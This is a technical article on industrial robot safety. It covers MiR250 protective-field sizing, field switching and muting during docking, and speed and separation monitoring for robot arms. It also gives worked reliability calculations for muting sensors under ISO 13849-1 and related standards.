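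The sizes also differ between versions of the plain robot. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2023) lists fields of 1,245, 1,915 and 2,855 mm for the three fastest speed bands, and the guide's version history records a change of field sizes in June 2023. Anyone planning an aisle or a doorway therefore needs the manual that matches the robot's hardware and software.

### How long a field has to be

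Each forward field in the shelf-carrier guide is exactly 215 mm longer than the stopping distance measured at the top speed of its band. In reverse, the difference is 65 mm, the tolerance that Mobile Industrial Robots adds for the way scanners measure distance. Because the top speed determines the field length for the whole band, a robot driving at 1.35 m/s has the same 1,930 mm field as one driving at 1.70 m/s and stops with far more room to spare.

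The stopping distances fit a simple formula to within about 20 mm:

stopping distance = 0.33 × v + 0.40 × v²

The speed v is in m/s and the result is in metres. The formula is a fit to the published figures, not the company's own. The first term corresponds to a delay of a third of a second before braking begins, and the second to a steady deceleration of 1.25 m/s². The delay accounts for most of the distance at 0.3 m/s, and braking accounts for most of it at 2.07 m/s.

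The company measured these distances with a new robot on a laboratory floor and does not guarantee them anywhere else. Each site needs its own brake test, because load, wear, slope and floor surface affect the result. According to Mobile Industrial Robots, the tester drives the robot at 0.05 m/s below the top of each speed band and brakes it five times at that speed. Without this margin, the robot might exceed the band and activate the next field, so the test would measure the wrong one.

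These fields are long enough for a person who stands still. The separation-distance formula for a light curtain allows for someone approaching at 1.6 m/s, but the MiR250's forward fields add only 215 mm to the stopping distance. On the fitted figures, if a person kept walking towards a robot driving at 2.07 m/s, the two would collide about 0.75 s after the person entered the field, with the robot still moving at about 1.55 m/s. Mobile Industrial Robots lists walking towards the moving robot among the residual risks that staff must know about.

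### Turning, load and switching delay

A turning robot swings its corners outwards, so speed alone doesn't determine the space it needs. The two wheel speeds also give the rate of turn:

speed = (v_L + v_R) / 2

turn rate = (v_R − v_L) / b

Here v_L and v_R are the speeds of the left and right wheels, and b is the distance between them. The shelf-carrier version has a turning limit of 0.75 radians per second, which Mobile Industrial Robots equates with a 0.303 m/s difference in wheel speed, so b is about 0.40 m. With the wheels at 0.35 and 0.45 m/s, the robot drives at 0.40 m/s and turns at about 14 degrees per second. Below 15 degrees per second, its field extends 140 mm to each side at low speed, and above that rate it extends 155 mm. The 2020 guide has a single value of 210 mm for the sides at all speeds.

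Mobile Industrial Robots' *Field switching and Personnel detection* describes protective fields on another of the company's robots, the MiR1200 Pallet Jack, that also bend in the direction of a turn and grow when the robot carries a payload.

Carrying a shelf changes the MiR250's protective fields more than turning does. The robot drives under the shelf and raises pins to hold it. The safety PLC takes raised pins as the signal that a shelf is on board and switches to a different set of fields. The robot's top speed drops to 1.3 m/s. In the fastest band with a shelf, 0.90 to 1.30 m/s, the forward field grows from 1,310 to 1,420 mm and the side fields from 155 to 500 mm.

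These fields have blind spots where the shelf's legs stand, since the scanners would otherwise detect the legs and stop the robot. The blind spots work like fixed blanking in a light curtain, except that the position of the pins turns them on and off. The pins can be raised even when the shelf is crooked or missing. If the shelf is crooked, its legs fall outside the blind spots, and the scanners stop the robot as soon as it starts to move. If there is no shelf, the blind spots stay on with no legs in them.

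Switching also takes time, so an accelerating robot may pass the old field's speed limit before the longer field becomes active. At 1.70 m/s the 1,930 mm field has its usual 215 mm margin, of which 65 mm is scanner tolerance. If the other 150 mm is spare, it covers slightly less than 0.09 m/s of overspeed, because each extra 0.1 m/s adds about 170 mm to the stopping distance. A robot accelerating at an assumed 0.5 m/s² would exceed that overspeed in about 0.18 s. Designers can avoid depending on the margin by activating the longer field before the robot reaches the limit and keeping it active during braking until the speed has actually fallen.

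### When the speed signal is wrong

The robot stops if its speed signal is implausible. Mobile Industrial Robots lists two such cases, a fault that the safety system detects and a discrepancy that the motor control system detects. Two other functions use the encoder readings directly. One stops the robot if a wheel exceeds the maximum speed, for example on a steep slope. The other stops it if the wheels' speeds differ by more than a set limit, which can happen when one loses traction.

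Comparing the wheels would not by itself detect an encoder that reads 0.2 m/s too low, because the error looks much like a gentle turn. The motor control has to find that kind of error another way, such as by checking the reading against the speed it has commanded.

Encoders also measure wheel rotation rather than movement over the floor. If the wheels lock and the robot slides, the encoders read zero while the robot keeps moving. The floor must therefore be dry, and the installer has to test the robot on the surfaces it will use. Wheel wear, by contrast, causes an error in the safe direction. A drive wheel that has worn from 200 to 196 mm covers 2% less ground per turn, so the robot is slightly slower than its encoders indicate and its protective field is, if anything, too long.

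### What a wrong field costs

Suppose the robot is driving at 2.1 m/s but the 360 mm field is active, as though it were doing 0.5 m/s. A person standing ahead then goes undetected until the robot is 360 mm away. If stopping takes the full 2,850 mm of the correct field and the robot brakes evenly, the speed on reaching the person is

v = 2.1 × √(1 − 360 / 2,850) ≈ 1.96 m/s

The robot has lost only 13% of its kinetic energy. The same formula gives the result for the other fields in the 2020 guide:

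| Field active at 2.1 m/s (mm) | Speed on reaching the person (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 2,850 (correct) | 0 |
| 2,100 | 1.08 |
| 1,350 | 1.52 |
| 780 | 1.79 |
| 360 | 1.96 |
| 180 | 2.03 |

This illustration leaves out reaction time. The later measurements suggest a delay of a third of a second, during which the robot would travel about 0.7 m before it began to brake, so it would cover the 360 mm and hit the person at its full 2.1 m/s.

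Choosing a field only one step too short still means a collision at walking pace or close to it. Each field is safe only for its own range of speeds, and the manufacturer's tests don't cover its use at other speeds. If a learned model made the selection, limiting it to fields already checked would prevent it from inventing an unsafe one, but it could still choose the wrong field for the robot's speed.

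A field that is too long does much less harm than one that is too short. A robot creeping towards a shelf with the 2,850 mm field active would stop well short of the shelf, and the plant would lose time. When the robot's speed is in doubt, a designer can therefore have it stop or activate the longest field.

### Docking with the fields muted

Docking is a harder case because the robot must come so close to a charging station or shelf that even a short field would stop it. The MiR250 therefore mutes its fields when it docks. According to Mobile Industrial Robots, muting starts when the robot reaches an entry position about one metre from its docking marker. At 0.3 m/s, the highest speed allowed with muted fields, it covers that metre in a little over three seconds.

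The manuals differ on what is left of the fields. In the 2020 guide, muting reduces their size and turns off collision detection. In the shelf-carrier guide it disables them, and Mobile Industrial Robots warns that with muted fields the robot will not stop at all for obstacles that it detects. Several compensating measures take the place of detection:

- The safety system monitors the speed of both drive wheels and stops the robot if either exceeds 0.3 m/s.
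- All the signal lights flash yellow, and the robot gives an audible warning if the installer has configured one. The installer has to make sure that people can hear it above the noise of the plant.
- Tape or similar marking on the floor shows the operating hazard zone, which must extend at least one metre from the dangerous area in every direction. Staff must stay out while the robot is there, and nobody may have a workstation inside.
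- An escape route at least 0.5 m wide and 2.1 m high must remain free on each side of the robot, in hazard zones as elsewhere.

Of these measures, the safety system enforces only the speed limit. The others depend on people noticing a warning, obeying a line on the floor, or having enough room to step aside. This is weaker protection than a pallet that fills the opening in front of a light curtain, because nothing physically keeps a person out. *Mobile Industrial Robots' general precautions for the pallet jack* are also relevant here.

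Mobile Industrial Robots warns in its *General safety precautions* that a person standing next to the robot while its fields are muted risks injury from an impact.

According to Mobile Industrial Robots, muting continues after the approach until the robot has undocked and started a new action for which it must plan a path. The fields stay muted during a simple movement directly after docking, such as reversing a set distance. Users can also add muting to any mission they program, or select it while steering the robot by hand.

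### The reliability figures

Mobile Industrial Robots' *Safety functions overview* gives the following values, which match those in the shelf-carrier guide:

| Safety function | PL | PFH | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field switching | d | 4.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| Personnel detection | d | 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| Speed monitor with muted fields | d | 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The category describes the structure of the control system. In Category 3, a single fault does not disable the safety function. In Category 2, the system tests the function at intervals, and a fault between tests can disable it.

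Selecting a field thus has the same performance level as detecting a person in it. This makes sense, because a failure of either can prevent the robot from stopping in time to avoid hitting someone. The PFH for field switching corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 285 years of continuous running, and the PFH for personnel detection to one in about 155 years. The two values add up to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, slightly above the range for PL d. The sum probably overstates the risk, because the two functions are likely to share some parts, and the sum counts failures of those parts twice.

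The overview gives a performance level for the speed monitor that takes over once the protective fields are muted, but not for the decision to mute them. If the robot mutes its fields in the wrong place, the monitor still limits the robot to 0.3 m/s but does not detect people.

A further input lets equipment mounted on top of the robot slow it down, for instance while a lift is raised. It uses two wires, and the robot drives at normal speed only while both carry 24 V. If either drops to 0 V, the robot slows to 0.3 m/s, so a broken wire has the same effect as a deliberate request. The 2020 guide lists this input among the robot's safety-related interfaces, but Mobile Industrial Robots' *Reduced speed interface* says the function is not safety-rated and warns against using it to reduce a safety risk. Slowing the robot when either wire loses voltage is good design, but it doesn't establish how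 reliably the rest of the system responds.

### What the standards require

ISO 3691-4 is the type-C standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include mobile robots like the MiR250. The 2023 edition replaced the first, from 2020. The MiR250 guide, dated July 2020, predates the current edition and refers to both ISO 3691-4 and an older European standard, EN 1525. Designers should also check whether ISO has amended the 2023 text.

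The standard requires a truck to detect people across at least the full width of the truck and its load in the direction of travel, and to stop before its rigid parts touch a person standing in the way. Personnel detection must reach PL d. Two test cylinders represent the person. One, 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, lies across the path like a body. The other, 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high, stands upright like a leg. The MiR250's scanners react to obstacles wider than about 70 mm.

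A truck that switches fields must always have an active field long enough for it to stop at its current speed and load. A working scanner does not meet that requirement if the selected field is too short, so field selection needs the same care as detection. When detection is muted, the speed limit is 0.3 m/s, the value the MiR250 monitors. Mobile Industrial Robots also cites ISO 3691-4 and EN 1525 for the marked hazard zones.

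IEC 62046 covers the same technique for machines in general, under the name automatic selection of detection zones. Here too, the July 2026 edition is the one to consult. For a mobile robot, ISO 3691-4 takes precedence because it is the type-C standard.

### Changing a field

The fields are stored in a configuration file for the robot's safety equipment, made by the sensor company SICK. The file is specific to a version of the robot. For one variant, Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Dynamic HW 2.0 SW 2.x* names the exact file for its hardware and software. The shelf-carrier guide also prints a checksum, a short code calculated from the configuration, which shows whether somebody has altered it.

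Mobile Industrial Robots states that changing this configuration requires a new CE certification because a modified robot may no longer stop in time. The company accepts no responsibility for the robot's safety after such a change. The published PL and PFH values also no longer apply, and whoever made the change has to determine new ones. The CE mark is the manufacturer's own declaration, so "a new certification" means in practice that somebody has to reassess the modified robot's conformity and take responsibility for the result. The 2020 guide advises against any modification unless a competent third party evaluates it.

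Each field length in the figures above depends on a stopping distance, a speed band and a margin, which the company tested together. Shortening a field by 200 mm to get the robot through a narrow passage would use up nearly all of the 215 mm margin, which includes the scanner tolerance.

Lengthening a field also counts as a change. If the on-site brake test shows that the robot needs more room than its fields allow, the 2020 guide calls for larger fields, which require a new configuration. An installer with a slippery floor must therefore repeat the assessment, improve the floor, or keep the robot off it.

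## When may a robot arm move faster or slower near people?

A fixed robot arm usually adjusts its speed to where people are, whereas a mobile robot adjusts its protective field to its speed. In manual reduced speed, the welding cell's teaching mode, the arm always moves slowly. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm runs its program automatically, and sensors slow or stop it as someone approaches.

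### Teaching an arm at 250 mm/s

ISO 10218, the type-C standard for industrial robots, has long limited manual reduced speed to 250 mm/s. The limit applies at the tool centre point, a reference point on the arm's tool. The limit is less than a sixth of walking speed, so a person who notices the arm coming can step away.

If the arm starts moving at 250 mm/s towards a programmer who needs half a second to react and stop it, it travels 125 mm before the programmer reacts and about 12 mm more during 0.1 s of braking. At 2 m/s, it would travel 1 m in that half second and have 64 times the kinetic energy.

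The programmer stops the arm with a three-position enabling device, usually a switch on the handheld control. According to SICK's *sBot Speed* (2021), the instructions for a scanner-based safety system for Universal Robots arms, the arm can move only while the person holds the switch in its centre position. It stops if they release the switch or press it all the way in. Both actions stop the arm because a frightened person may either let go or clench their hand. To move this arm by hand, the programmer must also hold down a second button.

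A person must deliberately select the manual mode. In the same system, the mode switch sends two signals, and exactly one must be high. The first is high for automatic running and the second for programming, so a fault that makes both high or both low matches neither mode. Changing the mode also stops the robot, which then needs a manual reset.

This care is justified because the mode switch, when set to programming, turns off the scanner fields that would otherwise slow and stop the arm. SICK's *sBot Speed CIP* (2023) describes the logic for a similar system, used with arms from the Japanese maker FANUC. The arm may move if the safety controller signals a clear field or if the robot's own controller signals manual mode. SICK calls this muting. The emergency stop stays active, but if the manual-mode signal were wrong during automatic running, the arm would neither slow nor stop for a person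 in the fields.

Low speed leaves several hazards in place:

- A slow arm can still crush a hand against a fixture, because the clamping force depends on the motors as well as the speed. For a mode in which its robots slow down near people but keep moving, ABB's *Collaborative Speed Control add-in* (2026) recommends a separate function that limits the force on the tool and the joints.
- A welding torch or a hot workpiece is dangerous at any speed.
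- The elbow can swing quickly while the tool barely moves. This happens near a singularity, a pose in which a small movement of the tool needs a large movement of the joints.
- A colleague without an enabling device depends on the programmer to notice the danger and let go.

Some robots can also move faster than reduced speed under manual control. ABB's robots have a manual full-speed mode, and on the Universal Robots system the programmer starts at reduced speed and can raise it in steps.

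### A speed limit that depends on distance

In speed and separation monitoring, nobody holds a switch. The arm must always be able to stop before it reaches a person, so the permitted speed depends on how far away the nearest person is. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that work near people, gave the required distance as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks, normally at 1.6 m/s, from the moment of detection until the arm stands still.
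- S_r is how far the arm travels before it begins to brake.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is the allowance for reach, as for a light curtain.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

In this example, an arm moves straight towards a person. The sensor, controller and robot together need 0.15 s to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate, stopping from 1 m/s in 0.30 s. A laser scanner 300 mm above the floor measures the distance to the person. For a scanner at that height, SICK gives 1,080 mm for C and 65 mm for the measurement tolerance. The other values, including 20 mm for Z_r, are assumptions.

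| Term (mm) | 0.25 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h, person's approach | 360 | 720 | 1,200 |
| S_r, arm before braking | 38 | 150 | 300 |
| S_s, arm while braking | 9 | 150 | 600 |
| C, reach | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Z_d, person's position | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Z_r, robot's position | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| S, required distance | 1,572 | 2,185 | 3,265 |

At low speed, the allowance for reach makes up most of the required distance between robot and person. This allowance is needed because the scanner detects legs near the floor, and the person may be leaning forward with an arm out. At 2 m/s, stopping matters more, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed and a longer stop also gives the person more time to walk closer.

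With the speed v in m/s and the result in millimetres, the example reduces to

S = 1,405 + 630 × v + 150 × v²

A controller can solve this for v. With a person 2.5 m away, the arm may approach at up to 1.32 m/s. Within 1.4 m, the arm has to stop.

The measured distance thus triggers every increase in speed, and an error in it makes the speed limit wrong too. If the sensor measured 2.5 m when the person was 2.2 m away, the arm could run at 1.32 m/s when the correct limit was 1.02 m/s. The formula covers such an error only if Z_d is at least as large. Scanner manufacturers state a tolerance of a few centimetres, and a designer who uses another kind of sensor needs an equally dependable figure.

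### From full speed to a stop and back

Many products divide the approach to the robot into fixed zones, each with its own speed, instead of continuously calculating a new limit. The SICK system for FANUC arms works this way. SICK intends it for cells where people and the robot use the same space at different times, for example when a worker comes in to exchange a part.

Fences leave one way in, and a scanner covers it with three overlapping protective fields. A person walking in first interrupts the slow field, then the stop field, and finally the presence field directly in front of the hazardous area. (SICK labels them PF1, PF2 and PF3.) A visit that ends short of the presence field goes as follows:

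| Person | Fields interrupted | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| outside | none | full speed |
| walks in | slow field | slows down |
| comes closer | slow and stop fields | stops |
| walks back | slow field | stays stopped |
| outside again | none | restarts by itself |

In SICK's example settings, the robot has one second to slow to a tenth of its programmed speed. After that, it goes to its safe state if its controller detects a speed above 400 mm/s. The stop leaves the motors powered while the controller checks that the arm stays still, to within 1 mm in the example.

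If the person turns back before reaching the stop field, the robot simply returns to full speed once the slow field is clear. After a stop, four conditions must hold before it restarts automatically:

1. The person interrupted the slow field before the stop field.
2. The stop field cleared while the slow field was still interrupted.
3. The slow field then cleared as well.
4. Nobody interrupted the presence field.

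The order in which the fields clear matters because they are empty both when a person has left the area and when a person has walked through them to stand beside the robot. SICK therefore has the slow field end at least 65 mm short of the stop field on the robot's side. A person going in leaves the slow field first, while a person coming out leaves the stop field first. The controller can use this difference to distinguish the two, much as a muting system checks the order of its sensors.

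SICK also allows a version without the presence field, but its instructions describe how this version can fail when two people are present. One person waits in the slow field while another walks past, through the stop field and into the hazardous area. The stop field clears behind the second person. When the first person leaves, the slow field clears too, and the controller registers a valid exit sequence even though the second person is still next to the robot. SICK permits this version only where nobody can stand behind the fields or where there is never more than one person in the monitored area. The presence field solves the problem because the second person cannot get past without interrupting it. SICK recommends a depth of at least 750 mm so that nobody steps over it.

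Any error in the sequence or interruption of the presence field requires a manual reset. The reset button must be outside the hazardous area and the fields, where a person can see the whole hazardous area. That person checks the area before the robot moves again, a step that the automatic restart replaces.

### How much floor the fields take up

The SICK formula for the stop field is shorter than the one in ISO/TS 15066:

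S_stop = K × (t_system + t_delay + t_robot) + TZ + ZR + C

K is again walking speed. The three times are the response time of the safety system, the delay before the robot's controller begins to monitor for standstill, and the time the robot needs to stop if it is still moving when that monitoring begins. TZ is the scanner's 65 mm tolerance, and C is the reach allowance of 1,080 mm. ZR adds 350 mm if there is a retroreflector, such as a reflective strip, within 6 m of the field, because strong reflections distort the measurement. The formula has no term for the arm's own travel because it gives the distance to the edge of the hazardous area rather than to the moving arm.

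Assume 0.10 s for the safety system and 0.30 s for the robot at its reduced speed, and take SICK's example delay of 1 s. Without a retroreflector:

S_stop = 1,600 × 1.40 + 65 + 0 + 1,080 = 3,385 mm

The slow field must begin early enough for the robot to have slowed down by the time the person reaches the stop field. The extra distance is

S_extra = K × (t_system + t_delay) + TZ + ZR = 1,600 × 1.10 + 65 = 1,825 mm

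The slow field therefore begins 5,210 mm from the hazardous area, just inside the scanner's range of 5.5 m. One reflective strip nearby would add 350 mm to both results and move the start of the field to 5,910 mm, beyond the scanner's range.

Few factories can spare five metres of floor in front of a robot, and SICK provides a way to use less. The designer may cut the extra distance between the outer edges of the stop and slow fields to 500 mm, but the robot may then not have slowed down by the time a person reaches the stop field. The calculation must therefore use the stopping time from maximum speed, because the shorter stopping time is allowed only when the low speed is certain. If the stopping time from maximum speed is 0.60 s, the stop field grows to 3,865 mm and the slow field begins at 4,365 mm. This saves 845 mm of floor, but everyone who approaches triggers a stop 480 mm farther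 from the robot.

The system for Universal Robots arms applies the same rule by field switching. It starts with a large protective field and a larger warning field around it. When a person enters the warning field, the safety controller signals the robot to slow down. The controller switches to a smaller protective field only 500 ms after a safety signal from the robot confirms that its reduced mode is active. Until then the large field stays active, so someone who walks in quickly stops the robot sooner.

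The robot also returns to full speed more gradually than on the FANUC system. Once the small protective field is clear, the robot restarts at reduced speed while the person is still in the warning field. It returns to full speed when both fields are clear. The controller also checks that the warning field stays interrupted for at least 500 ms after the protective field clears. If the warning field clears sooner, the person may not have left at all, and the system carries out an emergency stop. At walking speed a person covers 800 mm in 500 ms, so the warning field has to extend at least that far beyond the protective field. Otherwise, the system would treat an ordinary exit as an error.

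### What changed in 2025

In February 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts of ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpieces and the program. The main changes to Part 1 include new requirements for operating modes and cybersecurity and clearer requirements for functional safety (ISO, 2025).

The new editions also absorb ISO/TS 15066. Most of its requirements went into Part 2 because collaboration between people and robots relates to the application and not to the robot alone (ISO, 2025). For the same reason, neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", and a buyer can't make a cell safe just by choosing a robot with that label. ISO gives the example of a small load that is harmful, such as a hot metal bolt, and a large one that is harmless, such as a box of paper tissues. Part 2 now has a binding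 annex on the separation distance, Annex L, and designers have to take the current formula from there. The name ISO/TS 15066 may return, since according to *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article in the engineering magazine Machine Design, it will eventually become a standard of its own.

The 2011 edition set a general reliability requirement of PL d with a Category 3 structure, but allowed a different requirement based on a risk assessment. In the 2025 editions, a binding annex to each part specifies the required performance of safety functions. Machine Design reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the old edition. Speed monitoring, the enabling function, monitored standstill and speed and separation monitoring each have their own clause.

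The required level also depends on the robot. Part 1 introduces Class I for very weak robots and Class II for all others. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, writes that Class I robots usually need only PL b, while Class II, which should include the vast majority of robots, keeps the usual higher requirements. PL b permits at least three times as many dangerous failures per hour as PL d. The lower requirement is defensible if the robot is too weak to do much harm, and ISO has added a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert.

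Both SICK systems predate these editions. The 2023 instructions rate the FANUC system at PL d and describe its automatic restart as compliant with ISO 10218, so an integrator who installs it today has to check the rating and the restart against the new editions.

### What permits full speed

In these systems, the arm keeps its full speed only while a safety-rated device reports that a defined area is clear. In the FANUC system, a 1 means that a field is clear and a 0 means that something has interrupted it. An internal scanner fault, a lost connection or a power failure also sets the safety outputs to 0, and the robot stops. Older versions of ABB's controller software likewise treat lost communication with the scanner as though someone had entered the area where the arm must stand still.

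"Clear" means only that the scanner has detected nothing. SICK warns that the scanner does not detect transparent objects, and that a person can stand undetected in the shadow of a badly placed fence. Operators can trust the result because its limits are known. The scanner has a configured resolution of 70 mm, its fields must cover every entrance, and a qualified person checks during commissioning whether anyone can enter undetected.

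In ABB's system, the robot's ordinary program slows the arm to 250 mm/s by default when someone enters the warning area, and to zero when someone enters the protecting area closer in. A separate safety-rated function called SafeMove stops the arm if it is still too fast 550 ms after someone enters the warning area, or still moving 650 ms after someone enters the protecting area. ABB describes a case in which only the ordinary program limits the arm's speed, because nobody loaded the safety configuration or somebody altered it. If a user standing in the protecting area then restarts a program after moving the arm by hand, the arm can start moving at up to 250 mm/s when it should stand still. ABB's remedy is to restore the safety configuration.

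A designer could also make the arm slow by default. It would start every task at 250 mm/s, for instance, and speed up only while it received a positive signal that the area was clear. This changes little with a safety scanner, because a failed scanner already has the same effect as an occupied field. It matters more with a device that sends a signal only when it detects a person, as a learned person detector might. When such a device sends no signal, the area may be empty, a cable may be broken or the device may have missed a person. If the arm is allowed full speed whenever there is no signal, it could move at full speed near a person in the last two cases.

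In the slow-by-default design, a missing signal only slows the work. Suppose the arm runs at 1 m/s when the area is clear and at 250 mm/s otherwise, and the signal drops out 5% of the time with nobody there. If output is proportional to speed, the plant loses less than 4% of its output. But the design doesn't protect against a wrong signal. If the sensor reports a clear area while a person is standing in it, the arm speeds up to 1 m/s, just as it would in the other design.

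## How reliable must the signal that relaxes protection be?

The signal that relaxes protection must be reliable enough that the safety function still reaches its required performance level when the relaxation is counted as part of it. A light curtain that fails dangerously only once in a thousand years still gives poor protection if a false muting signal switches it off every month.

### Why the trigger is part of the safety function

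The logic of a muting block shows how much depends on the trigger. CODESYS's *SF_MutingPar* documents a certified version of the four-sensor block, from a maker of software for industrial controllers. In simplified form, its safety output is

machine may run = curtain clear OR muting active

The machine may run if the curtain reports a clear field OR muting is active, so one incorrect input is enough to remove the protection. If the curtain fails and keeps reporting a clear field, the machine continues to run while a person is in the beams. The same happens if the curtain works but muting is active at the wrong time.

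Muting is therefore by definition performed by the safety-related part of the control system. IBF's *Mapping table EN ISO 13849-1* lists the term in both the old and 2023 editions of ISO 13849-1. An ordinary machine controller can supply information, but it may not mute a light curtain by itself.

Muting may lower the performance level (PL) that a function achieves, but not below the level the function needs. Under the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, including muting must not diminish the safety required of the function concerned. If a risk assessment requires PL d and the stop function reaches PL e without muting, a muting system may bring the total down to PL d but not to PL c. The exact wording for the 2023 edition is in its clause on specific safety functions.

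Designers also have to check which editions the standards cite. IEC bases the 2026 edition of IEC 62046 on ISO 13849-1:2023, but the final draft of ISO 13849-1:2023 cites the 2018 edition of IEC 62046. A dated reference applies only to the edition it names, so a designer who follows both standards may have to compare two versions of the muting requirements.

### How two ordinary sensors reach a useful level

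The output of the muting block depends on an OR, but the decision to mute depends on several ANDs:

muting active = M1 AND M2 AND correct order AND within the time limits AND enabled

A false permission now occurs only if several things go wrong together. In PLCnext's example, a person breaks one beam of the first sensor pair and then walks into the light curtain. Breaking one beam does not start muting, so the block requests a stop.

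This is why ordinary sensors can be good enough. Siemens' *Muting Light Curtain* combines a safety light curtain with a standard reflective sensor. The CODESYS block also accepts ordinary signals from its four muting sensors. However, the designer must connect safety-rated signals instead if the safety requirements call for them, so someone still has to calculate whether ordinary sensors are sufficient.

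The calculation needs three quantities. The first is the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each sensor, in years. A muting sensor fails dangerously if it keeps signalling a load when there is none. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of the standard also accepts reliable field data from identical components in similar applications if the manufacturer of an unrated sensor gives no value and the standard's own estimation methods do not apply.

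The second quantity is diagnostic coverage (DC), the share of dangerous failures that the system detects. ISO 13849-1 defines it as

DC = λ_DD / λ_D

where λ_DD is the rate of detectable dangerous failures and λ_D the rate of all dangerous failures. Muting sensors are easy to check because each pallet has to switch them on and off again, so a stuck sensor spoils the next sequence. ABB recommends a safety relay or safety PLC that checks for both changes in every cycle.

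Such checks count only if they happen often enough. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition suggests that cross-checking signals can be credited with a DC of 99% if it happens at least once a month, and with none if it happens less than once a year. A gate that handles a pallet every two minutes easily meets the monthly threshold, but one used only for a spare-parts delivery each spring might get no credit, even with identical sensors and software.

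The third quantity is β, the share of failures that disable both sensors at once. For two identical sensors, a rough estimate is

PFH = (1 − DC) × λ² × T + β × λ

where λ is the dangerous failure rate of one sensor per hour and T the service life in hours. The first term covers a hidden failure of one sensor followed by a failure of the other. The second covers failures with a common cause. (The estimate leaves out a third contribution, in which the second sensor fails before the next pallet reveals the first fault, because it is tiny on a busy line.)

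### Adding up the chain

The PFH values of all the parts whose failure can defeat the stop add up. DGUV describes adding them as the preferred method in ISO 13849-1. For this illustration, assume these values for a stop function without muting:

| Part | PFH |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Safety controller | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Contactors | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is in the range for PL e. Now add muting sensors with an MTTFD of 50 years, which gives a λ of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a service life of 20 years:

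| Muting sensors | PFH of sensors | PFH of whole function | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, unchecked | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
| Two, DC 0%, β 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
| Two, DC 99%, β 10% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| Two, DC 99%, β 2% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |

Adding a second sensor without checking it only halves the risk from the muting sensors. Checking it with every pallet cuts the remaining risk by almost four-fifths, and the function reaches PL d with sensors that have no safety rating. Even with the best pair in the table, the function drops just below PL e. With an MTTFD of 100 years instead of 50, the total would be about 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the function would stay within PL e.

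These ranges cover only PFH. A performance level also depends on the structure of the system, its software and measures against design errors, so a total PFH in the right range is not enough to establish the level. The second digit of a PFH value is not worth arguing about, because different estimation methods can give different values, as ISO notes in its technical report ISO/TR 13849-3, which offers more exact formulas for systems with one or two channels.

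Annex H of IEC 62046:2026 gives guidance on this calculation. It treats the muting sensors as a subsystem, with one block diagram for two sensors and another for four. It covers preconditions, diagnostics and common-cause failures, and works through examples under both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, the related standard that uses SIL. The four-sensor diagram comes with a "pre-transformation", presumably a step that reduces four sensors to a simpler structure before the calculation. Annex H is informative, so it offers a method without requiring a particular result. Its inclusion still suggests that muting sensors need a reliability assessment, even when they are considered "only" process sensors. A designer should replace the assumptions in the illustration above with the annex's preconditions and data for the actual sensors.

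### When both sensors fail for the same reason

In the last row of the table, common-cause failures account for about five-sixths of the sensors' PFH. Once the system finds individual faults quickly, better checking lowers the PFH only slightly, and the designer has to look for events that affect both sensors together.

Suppose one bracket carries the reflectors for M1 and M2, and a forklift knocks it out of line. Both sensors lose their light at the same moment and signal a load. The order check does not catch this, because the CODESYS and ABB blocks accept two sensors that switch in the same program cycle as a valid start. If the enable signal is on and the sensors beyond the curtain are free, muting begins with no pallet present.

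Muting would then last until the time limit expired. With the limit of about 12 s that suited the pallet in the earlier example, the curtain would be off for that long before the block reported an error and stopped the machine. The CODESYS block allows limits of up to 10 minutes, and ABB's allows up to 120 minutes. If a long limit is set to avoid a few nuisance stops, a bent bracket can leave the machine unguarded for much longer.

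ABB recommends two different kinds of sensor, such as a mechanical limit switch and a photocell, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. For example, dust on a photocell's lens does not affect a limit switch. Separate brackets and cables also reduce this risk. Annex F of ISO 13849-1 groups such measures under headings including separation, diversity, training and environmental influences. DGUV adds that designers usually assess these measures for each subsystem, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must document the assessment.

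A short circuit between the two sensor wires is another shared fault. CODESYS says its block does not identify the short circuit but treats it as an incorrect muting sequence. This should not cause unwanted muting, but CODESYS leaves users to consider the case in their own risk analysis.

### Where an ordinary process signal takes part

Certified muting systems also use non-safety-rated signals from the ordinary machine controller. This works because such a signal can never start muting on its own, though systems vary considerably in how much the rated part can still check.

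The muting enable, the controller's signal that a pallet is due, is the most cautious use because the muting block still requires all the usual sensor signals in the usual order. In the CODESYS block, the enable must stay on until the second sensor has switched. If the enable is missing when a pallet arrives, the block stops the machine. If the enable is stuck on, the sensors must still produce a valid sequence, so the system loses a defence against tampering but keeps its other checks.

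The enable input also accepts a constant, so a designer can set it permanently to "on" and the block will run normally without the extra protection. The enable should therefore count towards the performance level only if something checks that it changes.

The ordinary signal has a larger role in Smart Process Gating, Leuze's alternative in which the machine's PLC signals that a load is coming and the load must then interrupt the curtain within four seconds. If the signal never comes, the load interrupts an active curtain and the machine stops. A false signal is worse, because for up to four seconds the curtain would treat a person interrupting it as the load. At walking speed a person covers 6.4 m in that time, so someone well away from the opening could still reach it.

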